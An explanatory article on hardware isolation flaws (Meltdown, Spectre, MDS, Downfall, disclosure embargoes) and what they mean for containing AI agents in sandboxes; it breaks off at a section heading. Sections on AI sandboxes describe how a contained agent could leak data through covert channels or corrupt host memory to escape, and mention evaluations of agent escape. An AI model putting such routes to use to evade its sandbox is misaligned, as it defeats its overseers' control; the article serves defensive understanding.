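# What hardware isolation failures imply for containing capable AI

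## How computers keep programs apart, and why AI containment depends on it

Hardware isolation is the set of mechanisms in a processor and its memory that stop programs on one machine from reading or changing each other's data. Shared computing depends on it, since a phone runs apps from dozens of companies and a cloud provider rents parts of one server to unrelated customers. Since 2018, researchers have repeatedly found ways to bypass these mechanisms, beginning with Meltdown and Spectre, two flaws that between them affected all modern Intel processors and many from other makers.

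These failures matter for AI because developers use the same mechanisms for containment, which means limiting what an AI system can read, change or reach, whatever it tries to do. An AI agent (a language model that carries out tasks by taking actions) often writes and runs programs. Its developer usually confines those programs to a sandbox, a restricted environment for untrusted code, built from the same parts that cloud companies use to separate their customers.

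### Processes, containers and virtual machines

The smallest of these parts is the process, a running program with its own region of memory. The processor runs it in user mode, where it cannot access the kernel, the core of the operating system that all programs on the machine share. *An accessible overview of Meltdown and Spectre, Part 1* (2018), by the security firm Trail of Bits, explains that keystrokes, network traffic and encryption keys pass through the kernel. A program that could read kernel memory could therefore read nearly everything. Microsoft guarantees in its servicing criteria for Windows that a process without administrator rights "cannot access or tamper with kernel code and data".

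A process still depends on the kernel to do things like open a file or send a message, and each type of request is a system call. Linux has roughly 340 of them, backed by tens of millions of lines of code, and a bug in the code behind any one of them could give a hostile program control of the kernel. A container is a process or group of processes that sees only part of the machine, with its own file tree, network addresses and list of running programs. The explainer *Let's discuss sandbox isolation* (2026), on shayon.dev, calls these arrangements "visibility walls" and says they are not security boundaries, because every container on a machine uses the same kernel. Docker, a common container tool, blocks 40 to 50 system calls by default and lets the rest through to the kernel. Google's gVisor puts a second, smaller kernel in between, which handles around 200 system calls itself and needs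 only about 70 from the real one, but programs run somewhat slower.

A virtual machine (VM) goes further by simulating a whole computer, with its own operating system, on real hardware shared with other virtual machines. Software called a hypervisor runs the virtual machines and keeps them apart. The real machine with its hypervisor is the host, and each virtual machine on it is a guest. *Isolation*, a set of lecture slides from a Stanford computer security course, states the design's assumption that malicious software may take over everything inside a guest but cannot reach the host or other guests, provided that the hypervisor protects itself and has no bugs. Microsoft counts a flaw that lets a guest read the memory of the host or another guest as defeating the boundary completely.

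Cloud companies wanted to run thousands of short jobs from different customers on one server, but full virtual machines start too slowly and use too much memory for that. *Firecracker* (Agache, Brooker and colleagues, 2020) describes software that Amazon's engineers built to run microVMs, which are small virtual machines with few features. A microVM keeps its own kernel but drops most of the simulated devices, so it starts about as quickly as a container. By 2020 the software was handling trillions of requests a month.

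Moving from process to container to virtual machine reduces the amount of shared software that a hostile program can attack, but the processor underneath stays the same. Weissman, Tiemann and colleagues (2023), in *Microarchitectural Security of AWS Firecracker VMM for Serverless Cloud Platforms*, tested Firecracker against known attacks on processor internals and found that the microVM itself gave negligible protection. Any protection came from the host and guest kernels and the processor maker's updates. Amazon agreed with that description but said that additional measures kept its own cloud services safe. gVisor's *Security Model* warns that any code on a system may be able to exploit hardware side channels, whether it runs natively, in a sandbox or in a virtual machine.

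### What programs share inside the processor

Software uses a processor through its instruction set, the list of operations the processor can perform. Below that list lies the microarchitecture, internal parts such as caches and predictors that designers hide from programs. Most of these parts exist for speed, and the need for them grew over decades. In a 2018 article for the computer maker Raspberry Pi, Eben Upton recalls that his BBC Micro, a home computer, took about 2 microseconds to run an instruction and had a memory cycle of a quarter of a microsecond, so memory kept up easily. A chip in one of his company's recent machines can run an instruction every half a nanosecond but may wait 100 nanoseconds for main memory, enough time to run about 200 instructions.

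A cache closes much of that gap. It is a small, fast memory next to the processor's cores (the units that run instructions), and it keeps copies of recently used data. Trail of Bits reports that a read from the cache takes 1 to 3 nanoseconds, compared with about 100 from main memory.

Speculative execution uses more of the time a processor would otherwise spend waiting. Programs constantly reach branches, points where the next instruction depends on a result the processor hasn't computed yet. A branch predictor guesses the outcome from what happened before, and the core works ahead on that guess. A short program in Upton's article takes up to seven clock cycles without speculation and about three with it. According to Trail of Bits, modern predictors are right more than 96% of the time on normal work. When a guess is wrong, the processor discards the results of the work it did ahead, but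 some side effects remain, including data that work brought into the cache.

A third way to get more from the same hardware is simultaneous multithreading, which lets one core run two programs at once so that each can use units the other leaves idle. The two programs share caches, predictors and small internal buffers while they run. Switching multithreading off can cut a processor's computing power by up to 30%, according to a figure Weissman and colleagues cite, so a company selling short jobs can serve fewer customers per machine. They assume that most such companies leave it on unless the companies say otherwise. Amazon switches it off for Lambda, its service for short jobs, but customers still take turns on the same core, and each program starts with the caches and predictors as the previous one left them.

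*This is how Meltdown works*, an online explainer, illustrates why leftover state matters with a fast-food restaurant where thick curtains and white-noise machines keep customers from seeing or hearing each other's orders. Even when these barriers work perfectly, a customer can learn about other people's orders by ordering fries and timing how long they take. If the fries arrive at once, the kitchen had already made some, so somebody ordered fries in the last few minutes. If they take a while, probably nobody did.

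The cache is like a tray of ready-made fries, since it holds data ready for quick use. A fast read means the data was already there, and a slow read means it was not. Either result can depend on what another program has just done. A side channel is an unintended signal, such as this timing, that reveals a victim's data.

### Lampson's confinement problem

The worry is much older than these processors. Lampson (1973), in *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, imagined a customer who gives private data to a service, a program that somebody else wrote and may want to keep secret. Lampson thought designers already knew well enough how to stop the service from reading or modifying data without permission, but the service might still pass its owner the data the customer had given it. Customers can complain about a wrong answer because it leaves evidence, but a leak generally leaves none.

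Some of the leaks Lampson listed are obvious, such as writing the data into a file that the owner can collect. Others are subtler. The service could encode a few bits in the bill. It could also vary how heavily it uses the machine, so that another program running at the same time could read the message by observing the system's performance. Lampson introduced the term covert channels for this last kind of path, defining them as "those not intended for information transfer at all". Such a channel is noisy and may be very slow, but Lampson pointed out that a suitable code would get the message through reliably as long as the service had any effect on performance, however small.

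Forbidding a confined program to call any other program would prevent all of this, but Lampson rejected that rule as quite impractical, since even reading a file or taking a turn on the processor involves the operating system. Instead, he proposed that the customer specify the program's visible effects in advance and the operating system enforce them, if necessary by slowing the program down or generating unneeded disk traffic. Because this could be very inefficient, he also allowed for an alternative in which the customer accepts some leakage and the system limits its rate. Both approaches require someone to list the channels first, and Lampson doubted that any rigorous method would find them all in a system of even moderate complexity. Since 2018, researchers have found many channels that nobody had listed.

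### Isolation as non-interference

Goguen and Meseguer (1982), in *Security Policies and Security Models*, supplied a definition strict enough for proofs. They treat a computer as a machine that receives a sequence of commands $w$ from various users and shows each user some output. A group of users $G$ does not interfere with a user $u$ if deleting all of the group's commands would make no difference to what $u$ sees:

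$$\text{output}_u(w) = \text{output}_u(w \text{ without the commands of } G) \quad \text{for every sequence } w$$

Suppose a file does not exist at the start and only members of $G$ can create it. If $G$ does not interfere with $u$, then $u$ will always get the reply that there is no such file, whatever $G$ has done.

Whether programs count as isolated depends on what counts as output. Goguen and Meseguer had in mind things like screens and listings, and they left out whatever users might learn by other means. *Isolation and Beyond* (Hunt, Jia and colleagues, 2019), written after Meltdown and Spectre, sets a stricter standard. Under it, a program's whole execution history, including its timing, should be independent of any other program's, even when both run at once on the same hardware. This is the sense of isolation that matters for hardware flaws. Ordinary computers constantly fail to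 meet it, since a busy program slows down the others on the same machine, so the practical question is how much information a particular delay reveals.

Operating systems have done far better at stopping programs from passing data through memory than through timing. In *Time Protection*, Ge, Chothia and colleagues (2018) point to seL4, a very small kernel with machine-checked proofs that programs cannot pass data through the storage it manages. They judged that the methods then available could not produce a similar proof for timing, partly because the instruction set hides caches and predictors from the operating system, which therefore has few ways to control them. *Proving the Absence of Microarchitectural Timing Channels* (2023) works toward such a proof by translating questions about timing into questions about stored state, where the older methods apply.

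### Reading, signalling and altering

Non-interference can fail in ways that do quite different damage. Sometimes a program **reads secrets** belonging to another program or to the kernel, while the victim does nothing unusual and gives no help. Meltdown, Spectre and the other transient-execution attacks do this by recovering data from the traces left by work the processor discarded.

**Signalling outward** takes two cooperating programs, one on each side of the boundary. This covert channel can carry more data than a side channel through the same hardware because the sender transmits deliberately, and Ge and colleagues call it the worst case for the amount of data that gets across. Security engineers have traditionally worried less about covert channels because they require a cooperating program inside the boundary. That reason doesn't hold for AI containment, where the program inside is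 the AI that might try to send data out.

A program may also **alter memory** that it isn't allowed to access. The main example is Rowhammer, a weakness of memory chips in which heavy use of some cells disturbs others nearby. This can corrupt data or, in the worst case, change the records that control who may access what, which removes the boundary entirely.

### What an AI sandbox holds

How much each failure matters depends on what else is on the machine running the agent's code. The model's weights, the numbers that training produces and that a thief would need to copy the model, are usually not there. They stay on the machines that run the model, which send its commands to a sandbox elsewhere and receive the results. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) built its evaluation software, Inspect, on this separation. According to AISI's *The Inspect Sandboxing Toolkit* (August 2025), Inspect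 stays outside the sandbox and sends commands into it at the model's request.

Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, adopted a similar design after making a mistake. An early version of its service for hosting agents kept the software that calls Claude, the session log and the code Claude wrote in one container, from which login credentials were accessible. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents*, from April 2026, describes how engineers moved the calling software out of the container and put the credentials where generated code could not reach them.

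When the weights are stored on separate machines, a flaw in the sandbox machine's processor does not expose them directly. Attacks on shared hardware reach data that passes through the same processor or memory chip. On a sandbox host, that could include other agents' work, other customers' data, and any keys the host uses to connect to the rest of the network. A stolen key might help an attacker reach the machines that hold the weights, but it would not be enough by itself. There is less separation when someone runs an open model and its sandbox on a single workstation, or runs a coding agent on a laptop that also stores personal passwords.

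Covert channels matter most when the sandbox has no network connection. An agent with open internet access can send out what it knows directly, and even the strongest virtual machine doesn't prevent this, according to the shayon.dev explainer. Ge and colleagues likewise considered covert channels in public clouds impossible to prevent between virtual machines that can communicate with the outside world, and set out to protect victims' secrets instead. A sandbox that is cut off from the network and holds something sensitive is much closer to Lampson's problem, as is a pair of agents that are supposed to work independently but share a host.

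Altering memory is the most serious of the three for a sandbox operator. An agent that gained control of the host could reach every sandbox on it. If the host also enforces the network rules, the agent could remove those too.

An agent will not attack processor internals by accident, because such attacks take intent and considerable skill. In 2025 AISI named accidental damage to infrastructure as its main concern. It was also running more and more evaluations that test whether an agent can escape, and researching defences against misaligned models that might attack their own sandboxes.

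## Meltdown and Spectre: the 2018 failure of process isolation

Before January 2018, most people who designed or secured computers believed speculative execution was harmless because the processor undoes the visible results of every wrong guess. *Spectre Attacks* (Kocher, Genkin and colleagues, 2018) describes the earlier assumption that errors in this discarded work had no security implications.

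The traces that speculative execution leaves in the cache were already known. Horn (2018), of Google's bug-hunting team Project Zero, pointed out that Intel's public manuals described how speculation can bring data into the cache even if the program never properly reads it. Researchers had also been recovering encryption keys from cache timing since about 2005. According to *Meltdown* (Lipp, Schwarz and colleagues, 2018), industry and academia accepted such leaks as a necessary evil of fast computing. They left the problem to developers of cryptographic software, who could write their programs so that timing revealed nothing useful.

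### Earlier warnings

Some warnings came close to describing the flaw. Hackaday (2018) mentions a paper from the early 1990s about the danger of fetching data into the cache across privilege boundaries, but nobody turned the idea into a working attack for more than 20 years.

Ristenpart, Tromer and colleagues gave a better-known warning about the cloud in *Hey, You, Get Off of My Cloud* (2009). For a few dollars, a customer of Amazon's rental service had about a 40% chance of getting a virtual machine onto the same server as a chosen victim. The customer could then use the shared cache to tell when the victim's machine was busy and estimate how much traffic its website received. On a laboratory machine set up like Amazon's, the researchers detected a neighbour's keystrokes, missing 5% of them, and timed the rest to within about 13 milliseconds. Earlier research had shown that keystroke timings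 this precise help an attacker guess passwords.

These leaks were slow and coarse. Two of the researchers' own virtual machines, working together, passed a message through the cache at about 0.2 bits per second. The researchers did not extract any encryption keys and explained why that would be harder in a cloud than on a single computer. Amazon maintained that the techniques would not work in practice, according to Microsoft's *New Type of Cloud Computing Vulnerability?* (2009).

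Ristenpart and colleagues nevertheless concluded that the only unconditional protection was not to share a machine, because, like Lampson, they doubted that anyone could list every channel. They proposed letting customers reserve whole servers, and calculated that a customer would never need to pay for more than one server's worth of unused capacity. Their advice did not depend on how fast the known channels were, so it held up better than Amazon's reassurance. They had measured a neighbour's behaviour, but in 2018 researchers showed that a program could read the contents of memory.

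### How Meltdown reached the kernel

Operating systems used to keep the kernel's memory mapped into every process's address space, which saved time because the processor could switch between program and kernel without changing its memory map. Each block of kernel memory had a permission mark that made the processor deny access to ordinary programs. The kernel's region usually included a map of all the machine's physical memory, so only that mark prevented a program from reading every other program's data.

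Meltdown defeated the mark through out-of-order execution, in which a processor starts on later instructions while earlier ones are still waiting for data. On the affected Intel chips, a forbidden read could fetch its data before the processor had finished checking permission, which Lipp and colleagues describe as a race between the fetch and the check. When the check failed, the processor discarded the results, but other instructions could already have used the forbidden value in a way that changed the cache. The program could then recover the value by timing memory accesses.

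The Meltdown attack read kernel memory at up to 503 kilobytes per second, with 0.02% of the bytes wrong. At that rate, copying a gigabyte takes a little over half an hour. A more widely applicable version ran at 123 kilobytes per second. The attack could reach all of physical memory on Linux and OS X, and a large part of it on Windows. One demonstration recovered passwords saved in the Firefox browser.

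Containers gave no protection because they share a kernel. The researchers, working inside one container, read the memory of another on the same host. Full virtual machines gave more protection because each has its own kernel. The discoverers' website, *Meltdown and Spectre*, lists cloud providers as exposed if they relied on containers or on an older form of virtualization without full hardware support. Later in 2018, a related flaw, L1 Terminal Fault, also exposed memory across the virtual machine boundary.

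Lipp and colleagues traced the problem in Intel's designs back to at least 2010. The attack's website lists nearly every Intel processor since 1995 as potentially affected, because nearly all of them execute instructions out of order. That technique dates back to an algorithm from 1967. The team could not make the attack work on processors from AMD or on designs from ARM, which most phones use, although it saw both execute instructions past a forbidden memory access. It could not rule out that the attack failed because its program was too slow. ARM said that some of its designs were affected.

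### How Spectre used the victim's own code

Meltdown depended on a processor letting a program use data it was not allowed to read. Spectre does not require that flaw, because the victim program reads the secret from its own memory, which it is allowed to read.

Programs share the processor's branch predictor, and on the processors researchers tested, one program's activity could affect the guesses made for another. An attacker could therefore influence how the processor ran ahead in the victim's code, making the victim briefly do something its programmer had ruled out, such as continuing past a safety check that should have stopped it. The processor would detect the error and discard the work, but traces of the victim's data would remain in the cache. Even correctly written programs were vulnerable. According to the discoverers' website, the safety checks that good practice recommends can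 make a program more exposed, since each one is another branch for the processor to guess wrongly.

Kocher and colleagues confirmed the flaw on Intel and AMD processors and on ARM-based phone chips from Samsung and Qualcomm. Their unoptimised demonstration read about 10 kilobytes per second, with the victim's and attacker's code in the same program. They also wrote a JavaScript program that read private memory from the browser process running it, although browsers are supposed to confine JavaScript from web pages to a software sandbox.

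Horn crossed stronger boundaries at lower speeds. An ordinary program on an Intel machine read kernel memory at about 2,000 bytes per second. Horn also read the host kernel's memory from inside a guest virtual machine at about 1,500 bytes per second, after 10 to 30 minutes of preparation on a host with 64 gigabytes of memory.

| Attack | Boundary crossed | Speed |
|---|---|---|
| Covert channel (Ristenpart and colleagues) | Guest to guest, both cooperating | 0.2 bits per second |
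| Meltdown (Lipp and colleagues) | Program to kernel | 123 to 503 kilobytes per second |
| Spectre (Kocher and colleagues) | Parts of one program | About 10 kilobytes per second |
| Spectre (Horn) | Program to kernel | About 2 kilobytes per second |
| Spectre (Horn) | Guest to host | About 1.5 kilobytes per second |

The slowest of the 2018 attacks read about 1,500 bytes per second. Encryption keys are commonly 32 bytes long, so even at that speed an attacker who knows where a key is can steal it in a fraction of a second. Copying 100 gigabytes of model weights would take about two years at the same speed, and more than two days at Meltdown's top speed.

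Spectre was also much harder to use, because the attacker has to fit the attack to the victim's software. Horn's guest-to-host demonstration worked against one version of the host's kernel. The attack on the kernel from an ordinary program relied on a Linux feature that lets users supply small programs for the kernel to run, because Horn had found no suitable code already in the kernel. The results proved that these boundaries could fail, but they did not give every cloud customer an easy way to attack every server.

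### Why several groups found the flaws within months

Horn reported Spectre to Intel, AMD and ARM on 1 June 2017, and Meltdown some weeks later. By the end of the year, three teams had reported Meltdown and two people had reported Spectre. Intel told a team at Graz University of Technology in Austria that they were the fourth to report the new class of attack, according to a *Wired* article that Gruber (2018) quotes. Paul Kocher, who had found Spectre independently of Horn, called it "a crazy coincidence" in the same article.

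Anders Fogh, a German security consultant who nearly found Meltdown first, disagreed. In *Behind the scenes of a bug collision*, Fogh (2018) compares research on processors to mapping unknown territory, with Meltdown as a single blind spot surrounded on all sides. Researchers all start from the same published map, so they see much the same frontier. By the end of 2016, they had shown that a processor did more work than necessary on a forbidden read before refusing it, and that branch predictors leaked information. Some were already looking for leaks in the machinery that executes instructions.

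The history of the individual discoveries supports this. Horn built on published work about branch predictors. According to Fortune (2018), he realised that a colleague's technique for learning from a processor's predictions could be reversed to steer them. Fogh had the idea of Meltdown by early 2017 and suggested it in March to Daniel Gruss and Michael Schwarz of the Graz team. All three were sceptical, and they finished other work first. On 28 July Fogh published his unsuccessful attempt in *Negative Result* (Fogh, 2017), remarking that most researchers would immediately think such an attack impossible because the permission marks forbid it. Horn had also thought it impossible and had left Meltdown out of the June report, but he then tested the idea and reported it before Fogh's post appeared.

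The Graz team returned to the idea because of a patch it had publicly proposed in May 2017, before Horn's report. The patch, called KAISER, removed most of the Linux kernel from each program's memory map to stop a lesser attack that revealed where the kernel was stored. Horn (2017) replied on the public mailing list the next day. Over the following months, large companies put surprising effort into getting the patch into Linux. Schwarz told the Taipei Times (2018) that the team wondered why, and concluded that the companies must be hurrying to fix something much worse.

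These discoveries were less independent than the count suggests. Fogh and the Graz team had talked, and the secret repair itself gave the team a clue. The August 2018 conference version of *Meltdown*, by Lipp and colleagues, listed both Fogh and Horn as authors. This is arguably worse for secrecy than coincidence would have been. An embargo keeps a reported flaw secret while companies prepare fixes, but it could not hide the published research that led to Meltdown, and the work of fixing the flaw gave skilled outsiders a further clue. A hostile group reading the same papers and mailing lists could have found it too. Whether one did is unknown, and the discoverers warned that an attack would leave no trace in ordinary log files.

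### The embargo and its early end

Alphabet, Google's parent company, told Congress in a letter that Project Zero initially gave the three chipmakers its usual 90 days (MacRumors, 2018). The embargo would then have ended on 30 August 2017. The companies needed longer because the repairs involved operating systems, compilers and cloud services as well as processors. They eventually agreed to end the embargo on 9 January 2018, more than seven months after the first report.

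The news broke a week before that date. Linux developers work in public, so outsiders could study the kernel changes even though the reason for them was secret. bit-tech's *Intel confirms Meltdown while Spectre hits everyone* (2018) attributes the early news to people who analysed those patches. On 2 January the technology site *The Register* reported that a fundamental design flaw in Intel's processors was forcing changes to both Linux and Windows. The next day Google (2018) published its account, explaining that public reports and growing speculation had raised the risk of attacks.

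The early disclosure left some organisations little or no time to prepare. Intel had told Microsoft soon after Horn's report but did not tell US-CERT, the US government's computer emergency team, until 3 January, according to techpartner.news' *Intel didn't tell US govt about Meltdown, Spectre until they went public*. Readers' comments below Horn's post quote a January notice from FreeBSD, a free operating system, whose security team had only recently learned the details and was still working on a fix.

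Intel defended not telling the government about the flaws. Government Technology's *Intel Confirms Security Flaws Were Kept Quiet for Security Purposes* quotes a letter to Congress in which a company vice president wrote that there was no indication of malicious use. That is weak evidence, because the attack leaves no ordinary log entries. A better argument for telling few organisations is that each additional one is another possible leak. But several competing companies already knew, and the leak came through the public patches.

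### The first fixes and their costs

KAISER became the main repair for Meltdown, under the name kernel page-table isolation. It removes most of the kernel from a program's memory map, so a forbidden read has nothing to fetch. Lipp and colleagues tested it and found that it stopped the leak, except from a few small regions that Intel's design requires to stay in place. Those regions hold no passwords or keys, but they could help an attacker locate the kernel. The industry was fortunate that this defence already existed. *A New Doctrine for Hardware Security* (2020) notes that KAISER's inventors had built it for a different problem.

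Without the shared map, the processor has to change maps whenever a program calls the kernel, which slows the program down. Programs that mostly calculate lose little speed, while those that constantly read files or send messages lose more. *The Register* warned of a slowdown on Intel machines while engineers were still measuring it, according to the page *Intel CPU Design Flaw Necessitates Kernel Page Table Isolation*. Google found a negligible effect on most of its own workloads, according to a company statement that a reader quoted below Horn's post.

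Page-table isolation does not stop Spectre, because Spectre makes the victim program read memory that has to stay in its own map. Some of the first defences came from compilers, which can insert an instruction that makes the processor wait for a branch's real outcome before continuing. Kocher and colleagues expected that doing this at every branch would severely reduce performance. Doing it only in security-critical code would leave gaps, since an attacker can use any code in the same program. Either way, somebody has to rebuild each program, which may be impractical for old software.

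The other early defence was to update the processor's microcode, low-level instructions that its maker can change after sale. When Kocher and colleagues wrote, operating systems had no documented way to clear the branch predictor when switching between programs. Intel later issued microcode that gave them one. A processor could also stop speculating altogether, but it would lose much of its speed. Kocher and colleagues considered any software or microcode defence a stopgap until further research.

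New chips could prevent Meltdown because it had a specific cause. If a processor checks permission before passing data on, later instructions can't use data the program isn't allowed to read. Lipp and colleagues expected a full check before every fetch to be slow, so they proposed reserving one fixed half of memory for programs and the other for the kernel. The processor could then recognise a forbidden address at once, and they expected the effect on performance to be minimal. Intel built protection against Meltdown into later processors using its own method.

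Unlike Meltdown, Spectre does not result from a misplaced check. Intel told Project Zero that a processor could be susceptible to these methods while working within its intended specification, and ARM also described its chips as working as intended. These statements were self-serving but accurate, because an instruction set defines the results a program must get, not the traces that discarded work may leave. Chip designers could keep such work from changing the cache, but Kocher and colleagues argued that secrets could still leak through almost any other observable effect, including delays in the arithmetic units, the connection to memory or the predictor itself. They concluded that instruction sets would have to specify what a processor may reveal, and that until then nobody could know whether a given piece of code was safe across existing processors.

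Spectre therefore became the name of a family of attacks. *SoK* (2021), a survey of software defences, includes attacks that exploit a processor's wrong guesses about data as well as about branches. *More Spectre/Meltdown-Like Attacks* (Schneier on Security, November 2018) reported that researchers had found seven attacks beyond the variants already published that year. Over the following years, other researchers defeated many of the defences against Spectre itself.

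## Microarchitectural data sampling: incomplete fixes under embargo

Most defences against Meltdown and closely related attacks worked only if the attacker had to specify the address of the data to steal. Page-table isolation, for example, left programs almost no kernel addresses to use. Such defences are spot mitigations, which stop a known attack but leave its root cause in place. *RIDL* (van Schaik, Milburn et al., 2019) showed that an attack that needed no address could get past all of them.

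Researchers published RIDL in May 2019 alongside two related attacks, Fallout and ZombieLoad. Intel calls the underlying flaws microarchitectural data sampling (MDS). Intel's first patches missed several variants that researchers had already reported, and the last of these variants became public only in January 2020.

### Sampling data on its way through the core

Data moving between a processor core and memory passes through several small buffers. Fill buffers hold data entering or leaving the core's own cache, store buffers hold values waiting to be written, and load ports handle values being read. Programs on the same core share these buffers. *ZombieLoad* (Schwarz, Lipp and colleagues, 2019) found that the fill buffer does not distinguish between processes or privilege levels. When a read ran into a complication, an affected Intel processor could briefly supply whatever the buffer contained,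 including another program's data. The processor then discarded the wrong value, but the attacker could recover it from traces in the cache, as in Meltdown.

The attacker had to sample whatever data passed through the processor and could not choose an address to read. Van Schaik and colleagues compare this to listening through a wall with a glass. Sampling worked best when attacker and victim ran simultaneously on one core, through simultaneous multithreading, but it could also pick up data left behind when programs took turns on the core. The attack crossed the boundaries between processes, between programs and the kernel, and between virtual machines. It also reached SGX enclaves, areas of memory that Intel designed to stay private even from the operating system.

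Stealing a particular secret was slow at first because most of the sampled data was irrelevant. The RIDL team recovered 21 unknown characters from a protected password file on the same machine in 24 hours, and 16 characters from a neighbouring virtual machine in the same time. JavaScript running in a browser's engine read a test string from another process at about 1 byte per second. In ZombieLoad, Schwarz and colleagues reported faster sampling, at 5 to 40 kilobytes per second depending on the variant. In one demonstration, they identified the websites a victim was visiting with Tor, a privacy browser, inside a virtual machine.

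Cooperating programs could transfer data much faster than a lone attacker could. On Intel processors released between 2015 and 2018, van Schaik and colleagues measured covert channels between virtual machines at 3 to 76 kilobytes per second. Even the slowest was more than 100,000 times as fast as the channel Ristenpart and colleagues built in 2009. A sandboxed program could therefore send data quickly to a partner on the same core, through hardware visible to neither virtual machine.

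Existing defences did not help, and some made matters worse. To stop L1 Terminal Fault, hypervisors had begun emptying a core's cache before running a guest, but this could push sensitive data into the buffers where RIDL could sample it. Fallout used the store buffer to leak data that the kernel had recently written. VUSec, the systems security group at Vrije Universiteit Amsterdam that led the RIDL work, says on its website *MDS* that Intel's newest processors were more vulnerable to Fallout than older ones because of the changes Intel had made to stop Meltdown. AMD could not reproduce RIDL on its own processors, and ARM knew of no affected designs.

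### From the first report to the May 2019 patches

The Graz team that had worked on Meltdown first reported a leak of this kind to Intel on 28 March 2018. By the end of August, Microsoft, on behalf of its intern Giorgi Maisuradze, the security firm Bitdefender and the researcher Volodymyr Pikhur had also sent Intel reports. Bitdefender and Pikhur had both found theirs as ways around the defence against L1 Terminal Fault. VUSec reported RIDL on 12 September and sent more demonstrations on 29 September. Another group reported Fallout in January 2019, and the Graz team reported ZombieLoad in April.

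Intel coordinated the disclosure, and the embargo kept many of these people from knowing about each other. VUSec was not allowed to share its findings with all the other academic teams until 1 May 2019, and it first saw Intel's full technical description on 10 May, four days before publication. The researchers best placed to check whether the patches covered every variant therefore had almost no time to do so.

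Intel's main fix was a microcode update that gave operating systems and hypervisors a way to clear the buffers when a core switched from one program to another. Some of its newest processors had protection built into the hardware. Clearing the buffers at each switch does not protect two programs running on the same core at the same time from each other, so VUSec recommended switching off simultaneous multithreading.

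Intel did not recommend turning off multithreading for all users, because doing so could slow their work and would not stop MDS by itself. VUSec agreed that some leaks would remain. Intel did advise customers to reconsider how they used multithreading if they could not guarantee that their machines ran only trusted software. Anyone who runs code written by an AI agent cannot make that guarantee.

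### What the May patches missed

VUSec found Intel's microcode updates online on 10 May, tested them the same day, and saw that the processors still leaked. On several models, the operation meant to clear the buffers filled them with old data, which could itself be sensitive. Intel said this bug affected only one family of desktop and laptop processors.

The patches also missed a variant named TSX Asynchronous Abort (TAA) after the processor feature it exploits. TAA leaked from the same buffers and also worked on processors with built-in protection against MDS, including Cascade Lake, then Intel's newest server chips. It was the fastest ZombieLoad variant, at about 40 kilobytes per second. Using TAA, a master's student at VUSec cut the time to steal the administrator's complete password entry, in scrambled form, from 24 hours to about 30 seconds. A later version took 4 seconds.

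Both teams had already sent Intel working demonstrations of TAA, VUSec among a set of programs in September 2018 and the Graz team in April 2019. In the last two days before publication, Intel asked both teams to keep TAA secret until 12 November. They agreed, and VUSec removed several details from its paper. It also left out any comment on the faulty clearing operation, so the version published in May described Intel's fix as it was supposed to work.

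Installing every public patch did not protect some customers. In *Intel's 2019.2 IPU (2019)*, the security advisory for TAA, Intel says that the existing MDS fixes also protected older processors against the new variant. Cascade Lake chips had no such fix in May because they supposedly did not need one, and van Schaik and colleagues date the first microcode updates for them to September. A cloud company that had bought the newest servers for their built-in protection therefore spent months exposed to a flaw that Intel knew about. Scanning for missing updates could not have revealed the problem. The company could only have taken precautions that did not depend on knowing about the flaw, such as not running untrusted programs on the same machine as anything secret.

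### The dispute over the second embargo

Intel told VUSec on 3 July 2019 that its security response team had missed the demonstrations sent the previous September, even though Intel had paid a reward for the submission. Cristiano Giuffrida of VUSec described Intel's message in May as "everything is fixed" and added, "And we knew that was not accurate" (Zetter, 2019, *New York Times*).

More broadly, VUSec complained that Intel built its fixes around the particular demonstrations it had received, without looking for the root cause. One later variant differed by a single line of code from a program VUSec had already sent Intel. Another leaked data that the processor was moving out of the cache, which VUSec had described in a draft of its paper that it shared with Intel in January 2019. VUSec says it spent months persuading Intel that this leak was real. In its view, the repeated embargoes gave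 the public a false sense of security and left Intel with little incentive to change. Engadget's *Intel fixes CPU security flaw it said was patched in May (updated)* (2019) reports that the secret had spread so far that the researchers heard about their own discovery from other people.

Intel confirmed in its advisory that it received VUSec's demonstration of TAA in September 2018 and the Graz team's in April 2019. It told Engadget that it took all reports seriously, whoever made them, and worked to have fixes in place before flaws became public. It also said that exploiting MDS or TAA outside a laboratory was complex and that it knew of no real attacks, though, as with Meltdown, the lack of known attacks is weak evidence that there were none.

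Intel also cited Daniel Gruss of the Graz team, who said the company took researchers' concerns "very seriously" and had improved its approach substantially over the previous year. Intel had funded research by both the Graz team and VUSec, so funding alone does not explain why the two teams judged the company differently.

Intel could have told customers in May that its patches were incomplete while keeping the details of TAA secret. It had good reason to withhold the method, since publishing a working attack before a fix existed would have helped attackers at once, and VUSec says it accepted the embargo partly to protect users. Intel gave a similar warning in November. CRN's *Intel's Newest Cascade Lake Chips Hit By New 'Zombieload' Flaw* quotes Jerry Bryant, Intel's director of security communication, who said the new fixes would "substantively reduce the potential attack surface" but that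 some data could still leak until a future update. Attackers would have learned from such a warning in May that there was something left to find, but customers could also have used it to decide whether to keep sharing machines.

Bryant's caution was justified. VUSec had tested the new microcode on 25 October, using demonstrations it had given Intel in May, and found that the microcode still leaked. Intel requested a third embargo on 5 November, a week before the second one ended. VUSec complained of "a new set of insufficient patches" in *Much ado about RIDL* (2019). The two remaining variants became public on 27 January 2020, before microcode to fix the cache leak was available. The Graz team, which had reported that leak in May 2019, therefore withheld its demonstration code, according to its website *ZombieLoad Attack*.

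### Downfall

Intel faced a similar problem again when Moghimi (2023), who had also worked on ZombieLoad, published an attack called Downfall. This time the shared part was a set of vector registers, wide storage slots inside the core that hold several values at once. An instruction designed to collect scattered data quickly could expose what other programs had left there. *Downfall* reports leaks between processes, from the kernel, between virtual machines and from SGX enclaves, despite all earlier defences.

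Moghimi took only two weeks to develop a Downfall attack that stole encryption keys from another user on the same machine. The attacker and victim had to share a core, either at the same time or by taking turns. The flaw affected Intel Core processors from the sixth to the eleventh generation, and Moghimi estimated that users had been exposed for at least nine years.

Moghimi told Intel about Downfall on 24 August 2022, and the embargo lasted almost a year. Unlike in 2019, Intel had not issued a partial fix that looked complete. But users who kept their machines fully updated during that year were still exposed to a flaw Intel knew about, and they could not tell this from the list of available patches.

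The eventual fix was a microcode update that stopped programs from using the instruction's results before the processor had confirmed them. Intel said the update could add up to 50% overhead to some programs, while tests reported by Tom's Hardware found performance losses of up to 39%. Programs that rarely use the instruction should slow down much less.

Owners can turn off the fix to regain the lost speed, but Moghimi advises against this even if their own programs never use the instruction. Ordinary operations such as copying memory also pass data through the vector registers, and an attacker can run a separate program that uses the instruction to read that data.

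## L1 Terminal Fault: a flaw patched in 2018 that worked again in 2025

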